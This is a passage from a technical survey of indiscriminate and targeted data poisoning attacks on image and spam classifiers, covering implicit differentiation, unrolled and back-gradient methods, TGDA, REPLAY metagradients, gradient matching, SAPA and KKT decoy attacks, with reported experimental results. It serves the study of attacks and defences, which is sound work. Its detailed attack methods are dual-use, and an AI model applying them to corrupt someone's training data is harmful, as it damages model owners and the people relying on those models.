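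Marchant and colleagues designed a new disagreement loss to go with cross-entropy and proved that the combination is consistent. The combination reached a larger disagreement discrepancy than the existing surrogates in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, so consistency usually seems to help in practice.

Consistency is harder to apply to poisoning because the attacker can only reach the models that training produces from $\mathcal{T}(D)$, rather than choose among all functions. The best attack on the surrogate within that set may be a poor attack on accuracy. A stronger notion, $\mathcal{H}$-consistency, restricts the choice to a given class of models. Marchant and colleagues note that the known results mostly concern simple classes such as linear models and one-layer networks.

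The theory of attacks is unsettled even for linear models. Robey and colleagues describe a dispute about calibration, a version of consistency that considers one input at a time. Two papers claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for training linear models against altered test inputs, and a third challenged this.

### Surrogates for certified accuracy

Certified accuracy, which some defenders care about, also changes in steps. It is the share of test samples for which the model is correct and provably stays correct if someone alters the input slightly. The certificates in the previous section instead limit the damage from changes to the training data. A poisoning attacker may try to weaken the guarantees for test inputs without reducing ordinary accuracy.

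A common way to obtain such guarantees is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a test input, adds random normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ to each, and returns the class that the model predicts most often. If the correct class wins a share $p > 1/2$ of all possible noisy copies, the prediction cannot change unless someone moves the input by at least

$$R = s \, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

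where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. $R$ is the certified radius. Certified accuracy at a radius $r$ counts the samples that the defender classifies correctly with $R \ge r$.

The attacker faces two step functions here. A sample counts only if its radius reaches $r$, and the radius depends on votes, each of which is either right or wrong. With a finite number of noisy copies, the measured vote share is flat between jumps, just as accuracy is.

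Soft randomised smoothing replaces each vote with a probability. With two classes, a noisy copy with margin $m$ contributes $\sigma(\alpha m)$ instead of 0 or 1, which approaches the original vote as $\alpha$ grows. Suppose four noisy copies have margins of 1.5, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3. Three of the four votes are right, so $p = 0.75$ and the radius is $0.67s$. (A real defender would use thousands of copies and allow for sampling error.) The soft version gives a radius of $0.25s$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $0.65s$ with $\alpha = 16$. The larger $\alpha$ is more accurate, but its gradient comes almost entirely from the copies nearest the boundary, which is the same conflict as with the tanh margin.

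To remove the remaining step, the attacker can minimise the average radius over the validation set, counting misclassified samples as zero. She then gains nothing by making wrong predictions worse, but this objective can lead her to target confident samples. Lowering a vote share from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the radius by $0.68s$, to $1.64s$, and the prediction stays correct. Lowering one from 0.52 to 0.48 makes the prediction wrong but reduces the radius by only $0.05s$. An attack can therefore shrink the average radius considerably without changing certified accuracy at a small radius.

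## Computing how a loss responds to the training data

The gradient of a smooth loss shows which changes to a trained model would do the most damage. To use it, the attacker has to trace those changes back through training to the data. Let $V(\theta)$ be the average loss on the validation set and $z$, as before, the numbers she may change. By the chain rule, the gradient of $F(z) = V(A(z))$ is

$$\nabla F(z) = \left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla V(\theta), \qquad \theta = A(z).$$

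One backward pass through the trained model gives $\nabla V$. The other factor is much harder to compute. For a small digit classifier with 450,000 parameters and one poisoned image of 784 pixels, it is a matrix with about 350 million entries, and each entry depends on the whole training run.

The attacker cannot leave this factor out because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the gradient is zero if she holds the model fixed while she adjusts the data. Practical methods therefore compute the product of the matrix and $\nabla V$ without building the matrix, or replace the product with a rough estimate.

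### Implicit differentiation

Suppose that training minimises a loss $L(z, \theta)$ and reaches its minimum $\theta^*(z)$. The gradient of the training loss is zero there:

$$\nabla_\theta L\big(z, \theta^*(z)\big) = 0.$$

If the attacker changes $z$ slightly and the victim retrains, the gradient is zero at the new minimum too. The left-hand side therefore stays constant as $z$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is zero:

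$$\partial_z \nabla_\theta L + H \, \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial z} = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta L.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for $\partial \theta^* / \partial z$ and substituting the result into the chain rule gives

$$\nabla F(z) = -\,(\partial_z \nabla_\theta L)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla V(\theta^*).$$

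The attacker can compute every term on the right-hand side using a single trained model, so she does not need to retrain it to find the direction of her next step.

In the threshold example, the two class means minimise half the sum of squared distances from the training points to their class mean. With three points per class, the second derivative of this sum with respect to the class 0 mean is 3, and the mixed derivative for the training point at 2 is −1. The mean therefore moves by 1/3 of any shift in that point, and the threshold by 1/6. The average cross-entropy has a slope of −0.0265 with respect to the threshold, so its slope with respect to the training point is −0.0265/6, or about −0.0044, as before.

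Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this approach in a 2012 paper, which Muñoz-González and colleagues credit as the first to show that support vector machines are vulnerable to poisoning. Training a support vector machine is a constrained problem, so their attack replaces the zero-gradient condition with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which generalise it to problems with constraints. Later attacks applied the same approach to several kinds of linear regression. All of these models have convex training losses, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

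The derivation fails when the minimum is not unique or is poorly conditioned. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. $H^{-1}$ multiplies a vector's component in the second direction by 1,000, along with any error in it. Training also has to get very close to the minimum. If it stops when the gradient in the second direction is 0.0001, the parameters are still 0.1 away from the minimum in that direction.

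If the curvature in some direction is zero, $H$ has no inverse. This happens with a model that predicts $a \cdot b \cdot x$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the best values of $(a, b)$ form a curve. The point that training reaches on this curve depends on the starting weights, which the formula does not include. A penalty on large weights removes the flat direction but still leaves two equally good minima, $(a, b)$ and $(-a, -b)$. The formula then describes how the current minimum shifts when the data changes, but does not account for changes that would make training end at the other minimum.

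Kinks cause problems even for convex models. For a support vector machine, the formula doesn't show when a moving point is about to stop being a support vector and lose its effect.

Cost is a further obstacle. With $p$ parameters, inverting $H$ takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. For the classifier with 450,000 parameters, $H$ alone would fill about 800 gigabytes. Attackers therefore solve $Hv = \nabla V$ with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $H$ with vectors. Two ordinary gradients are enough to approximate such a product:

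$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta + hv) - \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)}{h}.$$

Implicit differentiation removes the memory problem, but it still requires training to reach the minimum precisely, which Muñoz-González and colleagues consider too demanding for neural networks. Engstrom and colleagues write that its extensions to large non-convex models are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Unrolling and back-gradient optimisation

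Unrolling drops the assumption that training reaches a minimum. It treats training as what it is on a computer, a sequence of $T$ steps, such as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t),$$

and applies the chain rule to each step in turn, starting from the last. Let $a$ begin as $\nabla V(\theta_T)$ and $g$ as zero. For $t = T-1, \dots, 0$, the method updates

$$g \leftarrow g - \eta \, \big(\partial_z \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t)\big)^{\!\top} a, \qquad a \leftarrow (I - \eta H_t)\, a,$$

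where $H_t$ is the Hessian at $\theta_t$. The vector $a$ records how the final validation loss depends on the parameters at step $t$, and $g$ adds up the effects that the data had at each step. At the end, $g$ equals $\nabla F(z)$ for the model that these $T$ steps produce, whether or not it is a minimum.

In the threshold example with a step size of 0.1, shifting one training point moves the class 0 mean by 0.17 of that shift after two steps and by 0.324 after ten, approaching the 1/3 that implicit differentiation gives. Flatter directions take much longer. With a curvature of 0.001, 100 steps capture only 1% of the eventual effect.

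Each step has to be smooth, and the products must not grow too large. In a direction with curvature $c$, each backward step multiplies $a$ by $1 - \eta c$. If $c$ is negative or larger than $2/\eta$, the absolute value of this factor exceeds 1, and $a$ can grow exponentially.

Unrolling also needs every intermediate $\theta_t$, and storing them takes a lot of memory for a large model. The back-gradient method of Muñoz-González and colleagues avoids this storage by running training in reverse from the final parameters, adding back the gradient that each step subtracted.

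The forward step used the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the reverse run has not yet recovered, so the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters instead. If the class 0 mean starts at 0, one step takes it to 0.3, but reversing that step takes it back only to 0.09. After 60 steps forwards and 60 back, the mean would be at 0.997. This error does no harm in the example, where the curvature is the same everywhere, but in a neural network $H_t$ depends on $\theta_t$.

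Solving for the earlier parameters exactly creates a different problem, because it magnifies rounding errors. In the example, each exact reverse step divides the distance from the minimum by 0.7, so 60 steps would magnify an error about two billion times. Engstrom and colleagues rejected reversal for similar reasons, noting that even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible and that reversing it causes problems with numerical precision.

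Back-gradient attacks worked well on small problems. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, up to 20 poisoned samples raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the error of a network with ten hidden units to 25%. On handwritten digits, poisoning less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error of logistic regression.

Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the standard type of deep network for images, on 1,000 pictures of three digits plus ten poisoned ones. Its error did not increase significantly, whereas the error of logistic regression in the same setting rose from 2% to 4.3%. They concluded that deep networks seem more resilient, at least to such a small share of poisoned data. Poisoned digits optimised against logistic regression had no effect on the network.

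### Total gradient descent ascent

Implicit differentiation waits for the end of training before it computes a gradient. Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which Lu and colleagues turned into a poisoning attack, does not wait. It alternates between training the model for a few steps on the clean and poisoned data and moving the poisoned data one step along

$$-\,(\partial_z \nabla_\theta L)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla V(\theta),$$

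with every term taken at the current $\theta$. This is the implicit formula, applied to a model that has not reached a minimum.

The attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that takes an image and returns a version of it, to produce the poisoned images instead of editing each one separately. The images keep their correct labels. The gradient passes through the images to the autoencoder's weights. One pass generates all the poisoned images together, so the running time does not grow with the budget.

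The formula no longer has a firm justification, because it gives the derivative of a minimum and there may be no minimum nearby. In a direction of negative curvature, $H^{-1}$ reverses the sign, so the formula tracks a saddle point that training would move away from.

Lu and colleagues added poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set and retrained each model from scratch. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each of three attacks removed.

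| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | not run | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 |

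TGDA was the strongest of the three on every model, but the effects on neural networks were small. For the digit networks, accuracy fell by less than the share of poisoned data, and by much less when there were as many poisoned images as clean ones.

Back-gradient had looked stronger in its original tests partly because those used small training sets. Lu and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 3% and found that the attack became less effective as the training set grew. It was also slow, taking 2,153 hours (about 90 days) for the convolutional network on the full digit dataset, compared with 75 hours for TGDA.

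The attack did far more damage when it accounted for the model's response to the poison. The three-layer network lost only 0.02 points when the attack never updated it while adjusting the poisoned data, compared with 1.50 points when the attack used 20 training steps per attacker step. Using 20 attacker steps per training step increased the drop to 1.71 points but took ten times as much computation.

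Lu and colleagues concluded that neural networks are generally more robust to indiscriminate poisoning than logistic regression. But one of their results suggests that the TGDA attack had not reached its limit. Images optimised against the convolutional network lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from images optimised against logistic regression itself. A stronger attack therefore existed within the same budget, and TGDA did not find it even on the simplest model.

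### Exact metagradients by replaying training

Engstrom and colleagues returned to unrolling and computed the derivative through the entire training run, without truncating or reversing it. To save memory, their algorithm, REPLAY, stores only some of the intermediate states and recomputes the rest as needed.

Suppose training takes eight steps and passes through states 0 to 8. A state includes the parameters and anything else the optimiser stores, such as momentum. The first run saves only states 0, 3 and 6. To work backwards, the algorithm retrains from state 6 to recover states 7 and 8, differentiates through this segment and deletes the recovered states. It then does the same from state 3, and finally from state 0. In a long run, the algorithm divides each segment into smaller segments in the same way.

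With $k$ segments at each level and $T$ training steps, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states at a time and performs as many forward steps as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. For example, 18 passes through 40,000 images in batches of 250 take 2,880 steps. With $k = 15$, the algorithm would store about 45 states at a time instead of 2,880, and do the forward work of about four training runs. Differentiating a training step also takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass, because the step itself contains a gradient. Each update of the poisoned data requires this whole procedure.

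The replayed steps must match the originals, so the data order and every other source of randomness must stay fixed while the algorithm computes one gradient. The gradient is then exact for that run, up to rounding. For it to be useful, the training routine must also be metasmooth and the outer objective must be a loss, since the exact gradient of accuracy is zero.

In their CIFAR-10 attack, Engstrom and colleagues overwrote the first 1,000 images of the shuffled training set, without choosing the most damaging ones to replace. They started from the original images. In each round, they computed the gradient of the loss on a random batch from 10,000 validation images, then moved each poisoned image's pixel and label values by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.

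The victim was a double-width ResNet-9, trained with momentum on images that were randomly flipped and shifted. The paper describes 12 passes through the data, although its list of settings gives 18. The attack lowered the victim's accuracy by 14 points to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. Most of the damage remained when the same poisoned images were used in an ordinary training routine, so it did not depend mainly on the adjustments for smoothness.

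Gradient Canceling, published by Lu, Kamath and Yu in 2023, was the earlier attack that lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same comparison. It first picks a bad model and then searches for data that produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu had reported larger drops, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values.

The weak result for Gradient Canceling also seems to conflict with TGDA's 5.54-point reduction on ResNet-18, but the TGDA experiment used a different network and a slightly larger budget, and it added images instead of replacing them. Engstrom and colleagues did not rerun it. Unlike TGDA, the metagradient attack could also change labels. If both published figures are right, the metagradient attack reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much as TGDA, compared with at least ten times as much as Gradient Canceling.

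Either way, the 14-point drop weakens earlier claims that neural networks resist indiscriminate poisoning, because the attacks behind those claims may have been weak. A near-zero drop from back-gradient or TGDA is therefore no longer good evidence that a network is safe. The experiment does not show that neural networks are as fragile as linear models, since it did not include a linear model, and it covers only one dataset and one small network.

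### Shortcuts that avoid most of training

Several attacks save computation by replacing the bilevel problem with an easier one. Each introduces another surrogate, in addition to the loss that already stands in for accuracy.

One option is to maximise the training loss instead of the validation loss. The attacker then solves

$$\max_z \min_\theta L(z, \theta).$$

At the minimum, $\nabla_\theta L$ is zero, so moving the minimum slightly does not change $L$ to first order. The derivative of the training map therefore drops out, and the gradient is $\partial L / \partial z$ with the model held fixed. But the attacker can raise $L$ by adding samples that are hard to fit, even if they don't harm predictions on clean data. When Lu and colleagues tried this objective on handwritten digits, logistic regression's accuracy fell by only 0.02 points and the convolutional network's rose by 0.42.

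MetaPoison, which Huang, Geiping and colleagues published in 2020, differentiates through only a few unrolled training steps. It trains several models for $K$ more steps each on the poisoned data and averages the attacker's loss over the resulting models. The attacker has to hope that if the data push many models in a harmful direction over a few steps, they will also do so over a full training run. But later steps may undo the damage, and the gradient contains no information about those steps.

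MetaPoison was designed for targeted attacks. Lu and colleagues adapted it to indiscriminate poisoning, using two unrolled steps and 24 models. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 2.05 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA, and took 108 hours, modestly less than TGDA's 162.

**Feature collision.** An attacker who wants one test image $x_t$ misclassified can make a poisoned image look like $x_t$ to the network but not to a person. In its usual form, the method starts from an image $x_b$ of the class she wants the network to predict and minimises

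$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_t)\|^2 + \lambda \|x - x_b\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ gives the network's internal features for an image, and $\lambda$ controls how closely the poisoned image must resemble $x_b$. The poisoned image keeps the label of $x_b$. A classifier that learns to give this label to the poisoned image will then probably give it to $x_t$ as well, since their features are almost the same.

This needs no derivative of training, but it relies on $\phi$ staying the same. That is reasonable if the victim takes a known pre-trained network and retrains only its last layer. If the victim trains from scratch, the network learns new features, and the two images may have little in common under those features.

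**Gradient matching.** Geiping, Fowl and colleagues introduced this method in a paper called *Witches' Brew*. Let $Q(\theta)$ be the loss on the target image with the wrong label that the attacker wants, so that a low $Q$ means success. The attacker takes a model $\theta$ trained on clean data and minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle \nabla Q(\theta), \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta) \rangle}{\|\nabla Q(\theta)\| \, \|\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)\|}.$$

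The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, and it equals 1 if they point the same way. A training step of size $\eta$ changes $Q$ by about $-\eta \, \langle \nabla Q, \nabla_\theta L \rangle$. If the gradients are aligned, a victim who lowers the training loss also lowers $Q$, and so unknowingly carries out the attack.

The approximation holds for one small step from one model. Retraining starts from new random weights and passes through thousands of other models, where the same poisoned images may have quite different gradients. An attacker also cannot use alignment at a single model to predict where training will end.

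The threshold example shows this second problem. Suppose training adjusts only the mean of class 0, and the attacker wants the test point at 3.8 misclassified. If she moves the training point at 2 to the left by any distance, however small, the two gradients at the original model have the same sign, so their cosine is 1 and the objective is at its minimum. But a shift of 0.6 only moves the threshold to 3.9, which does not change the prediction. She would have to move the point by more than 1.2 to change it, and doing so would not lower the objective any further.

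### Preparing for retraining

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, try to make poisoned data survive retraining. Many different models can fit the same poisoned training set, and the attacker doesn't know which one the victim will end up with. Ideally, she would prepare for the least favourable of them:

$$\min_z \; \max_{\theta:\, L(z, \theta) \le \tau} Q(\theta),$$

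where $\tau$ is a limit that only well-trained models meet. Since this is too hard to solve, their method, SAPA, searches only a small neighbourhood of one trained model $\theta^*$:

$$\min_z \; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} Q(\theta^* + v).$$

To first order, the worst shift is $v = \rho \, \nabla Q / \|\nabla Q\|$. The attacker therefore computes $\nabla Q$ once to find $v$ and again at $\theta^* + v$, and uses the second gradient in the matching objective. This adds little computation. The alternative, optimising against many models with different starting weights and architectures, takes far longer.

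He and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 by changing 1% of the training images and retraining ResNet-18 from scratch, with 50 repetitions per setting. The table shows how often the model gave the target image the wrong label chosen by the attacker. The limit is the largest permitted change to a pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. Poison Frogs and Bullseye are feature-collision attacks.

| Pixel limit | Poison Frogs | Bullseye | MetaPoison | Gradient matching | Gradient matching with SAPA |
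|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 42.5% | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| 8 | 0% | 1.0% | 28.1% | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 10.3% | 16.7% |

Feature collision almost never worked, as expected when the victim learns new features. Gradient matching did much better, but less well than in its original paper. He and colleagues attribute this to training length, since the original experiments made only 40 passes through the data and theirs made 160. The attack's success thus depends on how long the victim chooses to train.

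SAPA improved on plain gradient matching in every row. Its largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the success rate rose from 62.1% to 86.8% at a pixel limit of 8.

It is less clear that SAPA works for the reason given. The search radius $\rho$ was 0.05, and a network trained from a new random start normally ends up much further than that from $\theta^*$. The neighbourhood also contains only models with the same architecture, as He and colleagues acknowledge. When they crafted the images on ResNet-18 and the victim trained VGG11, an older type of image network, the attack succeeded 47.6% of the time with SAPA and 42.9% without it. Changing the architecture lowered the success rate by about 32 points, and SAPA recovered about five of them.

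SAPA also strengthened an indiscriminate attack in which the data owner makes small changes to the images that *lower* the training loss. The network learns to rely on these changes instead of the picture, so it does badly on clean images. When every training image was altered, with a pixel limit of 8, the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8% to 21.2% without SAPA and to 10.9% with it, which is about the level of random guessing. When half the images were left clean, accuracy with SAPA was still 90.0%. The approach may suit owners who want to protect a whole dataset, but these results are little evidence of what an attacker who controls a few percent of the data could do.

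### Whether linear classifiers need any of this

Most of the methods above try to make the gradient through training more accurate or easier to compute. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues question whether attacking a linear classifier requires that gradient. They propose a heuristic that neither trains a model nor uses the training set.

The idea is to place wrongly labelled samples where the other class is most common. The attacker picks a class $y$ and estimates how densely its validation samples $D_y$ surround a point $x$:

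$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{|D_y|} \sum_{x' \in D_y} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the average distance between samples of that class. She then uses gradient ascent to find a point with high density and gives it the label of a different class. A linear classifier can only draw a straight boundary, so it cannot fit these points without misclassifying some of the genuine samples around them.

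To reduce the number of variables, the attacker constructs each poisoned image as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen validation images, $x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, and optimises only the weights $\beta_i$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this means optimising a few weights instead of 3,072 pixel values.

The densest region is generally not where the validation loss is highest. In the threshold example, suppose the attacker may add one point labelled class 0 between 0 and 8. The average cross-entropy is highest if she puts it at 8, which moves the threshold to 4.875. Class 1 is densest at 7, and a point there moves the threshold to 4.75. Either choice makes the classifier misclassify only the test point at 4.5, so here the heuristic does as well as the exact solution.

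Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with random label flips and existing bilevel attacks on linear support vector machines and logistic regression. They used pairs of classes, such as the digits 4 and 0 or pictures of frogs and ships, with 300 or 400 training images and poisoned samples making up to 20% of the training set. The heuristic reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier had only a weak penalty on large weights. It was also much faster, especially against logistic regression on CIFAR-10.

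If a bilevel attack causes fewer errors than a heuristic that doesn't optimise validation loss, either the attack did not find the highest validation loss, or the highest loss did not cause the most errors. Both explanations are plausible, and the comparison can't distinguish between them. For small linear problems, it makes sense to try the heuristic, which takes little compute, before relying on a bilevel attack to measure robustness.

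The argument does not carry over easily to neural networks, which can bend their decision boundaries around a few mislabelled points. Lu and colleagues found that label flipping, a cruder version of the same idea, had more than half of TGDA's effect on logistic regression but lowered the convolutional digit network's accuracy by only 0.01 points.

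## Objectives stated in model parameters

In most of the attacks so far, the objective depends on the poisoned model's predictions on validation samples. An attacker can instead state her objective in terms of the model's parameters. Distances between parameter vectors are smooth, and if she fixes the parameters she wants in advance, she can search for poisoned data without retraining the model at every step. But two models can have distant parameters and still make the same predictions, so the damage depends heavily on which parameters she chooses.

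### Away from the clean model or towards a target

Let $\theta_c = A(D)$ be the parameters that training produces from the clean data. One possible objective is to move the trained model as far from them as possible:

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} \|A(D') - \theta_c\|^2.$$

Another is to choose target parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{tar}}$ with poor accuracy and bring the trained model as close to them as possible:

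$$\min_{D' \in \mathcal{T}(D)} \|A(D') - \theta_{\mathrm{tar}}\|^2.$$

The formulas look alike, but the first does not depend on the test samples, whereas the second includes information about accuracy through the choice of $\theta_{\mathrm{tar}}$.

Both objectives are smooth in the parameters. The gradient of the squared distance is $2(\theta - \theta_c)$ or $2(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{tar}})$, which is zero only at the reference point, whereas the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. If the training map is also smooth, the attacker can differentiate either objective with respect to the data. However, an attacker who starts from the clean data starts at $\theta_c$, where the first objective has zero gradient, so she has to make a random edit before she can use its gradient.

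### Distance without damage

An attacker who maximises the distance between the clean and poisoned weights can end up choosing a harmless change. Suppose a linear classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$ and its clean weights are $w = (1, 0)$. Poisoning that changes them to $(10, 0)$ moves them a distance of 9 but changes no predictions, because $w \cdot x$ keeps its sign for every $x$. Changing them to $(-0.1, 0)$ reverses every prediction, although the weights move only 1.1.

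Distance also does not depend on where the test samples lie. In the threshold example, shifting the training point at 2 by $d = 2$ or $d = -2$ moves the threshold by the same distance, but only $d = -2$ causes an error.

Neural networks add another problem, because the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the network's parameters but not the function it computes. A layer of 128 neurons has more than $10^{215}$ possible orderings. Two training runs from different random starts can therefore end with parameters that are far apart and still make much the same predictions.

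Measurements confirm that parameter distance does not always predict accuracy. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) compares TGDA, the poisoning attack from the previous section, with methods that overwrite a trained model's parameters directly. The table shows some of the paper's results on handwritten digits. Relative change is the size of the parameter change divided by the size of the original parameters.

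| Model | Source of the change | Relative change | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | TGDA poisoning | 2.45 | 2.79 |
| Logistic regression | direct, gradient-based | 1 | 70.87 |
| Convolutional network | TGDA poisoning | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network | direct, gradient-based | 0.5 | 24.78 |
| Convolutional network | direct, gradient-based | 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Convolutional network | direct, random | 0.1 | 27.13 |

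TGDA moved the logistic regression model more than twice as far as the direct method did, but reduced its accuracy only one twenty-fifth as much. The last two rows are surprising because the gradient-based method is designed to do damage and the random one is not. The two changes were the same size but had very different effects.

Tezuka, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *Resilience of Wireless Ad Hoc Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar mismatch in federated learning, where devices exchange model parameters instead of data. They connected ten devices in a line, and an attacker at one end repeatedly sent its neighbour the same poisoned model. When that model had been trained with two digits' labels swapped, the distance between it and the models on all ten devices roughly halved. Accuracy fell only on the few devices nearest the attacker. After the attacker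 left, most of the attacked networks became more accurate than networks that had never been attacked.

This attacker injected models rather than data, and the researchers measured distance only in the first layer. Even complete success would have lowered test accuracy by only about 20 percentage points, because a model that swaps two of the ten digits gets about a fifth of the test images wrong.

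### Normalised distances and distances between predictions

One repair is to compare only the directions of the weight vectors:

$$\left\| \frac{w}{\|w\|} - \frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} \right\|.$$

This distance is 0 for the change from $(1, 0)$ to $(10, 0)$ and 2, the largest possible value, for the change to $(-0.1, 0)$. It solves the scaling problem for linear classifiers but does not depend on the test samples. The threshold classifier predicts the sign of $x - t$, so its parameters are $(1, -t)$. The normalised distance correctly favours $d = -2$, though only slightly, and only because of where zero happens to lie on the axis. If we replaced every $x$ with $8 - x$, the same formula would favour $d = 2$.

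Alternatively, the attacker can measure how far the predictions move. If $p(x; \theta)$ lists the class probabilities that the model assigns to $x$, she maximises

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \|p(x_j; \theta) - p(x_j; \theta_c)\|^2.$$

Swapping neurons no longer matters, because it leaves the predictions unchanged. But probabilities can change without changing any predicted label, and this objective does not distinguish changes that cause errors from those that don't. In the threshold example, let the probability of class 1 be $\sigma(x - t)$. The squared changes in this probability add up to 0.0199 over the six test points for $d = -2$ and 0.0202 for $d = 2$, so the attacker picks the harmless edit.

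Counting the predicted labels that change would be more informative. If the clean model gets a share $e$ of the samples wrong and the poisoned model changes a share $c$ of the predicted labels, the new error rate is at least $c - e$, because changing a correct prediction makes it wrong and only a share $e$ of the predictions were already wrong. With $e = 5\%$ and $c = 20\%$, at least 15% of the poisoned model's predictions are wrong. But this count is a step function, like accuracy.

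### Where target parameters came from

A target avoids some of these problems because the attacker can measure its accuracy before she looks for any poisoned data. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, introduced this approach. Their attacker edits the features $X_0$ of the training samples into $X$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w - w_{\mathrm{tar}}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|X - X_0\|^2,$$

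where $w$ holds the weights that training produces from $X$. The second term charges the attacker for the effort of editing. The name "machine teaching" refers to a teacher who picks lessons so that a student learns a particular model. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, notes that finding the smallest training set that teaches exact parameters is NP-hard in general.

Mei and Zhu make the problem manageable by assuming that the training loss is convex and that the edits can vary continuously. They then apply implicit differentiation, as in the previous section, to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of the training problem, so their attack still needs the derivative of the training map.

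Mei and Zhu chose their target models for reasons other than poor accuracy. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". Mei and Zhu set that word's feature to zero in all 4,601 emails, trained a model on the result and used its weights as the target. Their attack reached the same weights with an effort of 232, whereas setting the feature to zero took an effort of 390. Quite different training sets can therefore produce the same model, so the attacker can look for one that takes less effort to create.

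### Decoys and the zero-gradient condition

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, made the target do more of the work. They call it a decoy, and fix it before the search for poisoned data begins. If the training loss is strictly convex and differentiable, training on the clean and poisoned samples together arrives at the decoy exactly when

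$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x, y; \theta_{\mathrm{tar}}) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x, y; \theta_{\mathrm{tar}}) = 0.$$

The first sum is a fixed vector. The attacker only has to find samples whose gradients add up to its negative, which does not require the derivative of the training map. The method is called the KKT attack because a zero total gradient is the KKT condition for an unconstrained problem.

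In the threshold example, suppose the attacker may add a point to class 0 and wants the threshold at 3.7, which would misclassify the test point at 3.8. The mean of class 0 then has to be 0.4. Training minimises half the sum of squared distances to the mean, so at 0.4 the clean points 0, 1 and 2 contribute a gradient of $0.4 - 0.6 - 1.6 = -1.8$. A new point at $x$ contributes $0.4 - x$, which cancels this if $x = -1.4$. Adding that point gives a mean of 0.4.

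A good decoy needs a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. Otherwise another model would fit the mixture of clean and poisoned data better, and training would find that model instead. Koh and colleagues build decoys as follows:

1. Train a model on the clean data.
2. Find test samples on which this model has a high loss, flip their labels and add copies of them to the training set.
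3. Train again and use the new model as the decoy.

The clean model already disagreed with the original labels of these samples, so it fits the flipped labels quite well. By an informal argument, the decoy's average loss on the clean data exceeds the clean model's by at most the ratio of flipped to clean samples times the clean model's average loss on the flipped samples. If the ratio is 5% and the clean model's average loss on the flipped samples is 0.4, the decoy's average loss on the clean data is at most 0.02 higher.

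For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues also prove that two distinct poisoned samples, one per class and repeated as often as necessary, are enough to reach any attainable model if the permitted features for each class form a convex set. This greatly reduces the number of variables the attacker must optimise. On a spam dataset with 3% poisoned data, the KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% test error, whereas an attack based on implicit differentiation took 286 minutes.

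The KKT attack also depended less on access to the test data. When Koh and colleagues gave the attackers only the clean training data, the test error caused by the KKT attack fell from 22.6% to 16.5%, while that caused by the slower attack fell from 18.3% to 10.9%. They suggest that the slower attack overfits because it directly maximises the loss on the test samples, while the KKT attack uses them mainly to build the decoy.

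### An online attack with a convergence guarantee

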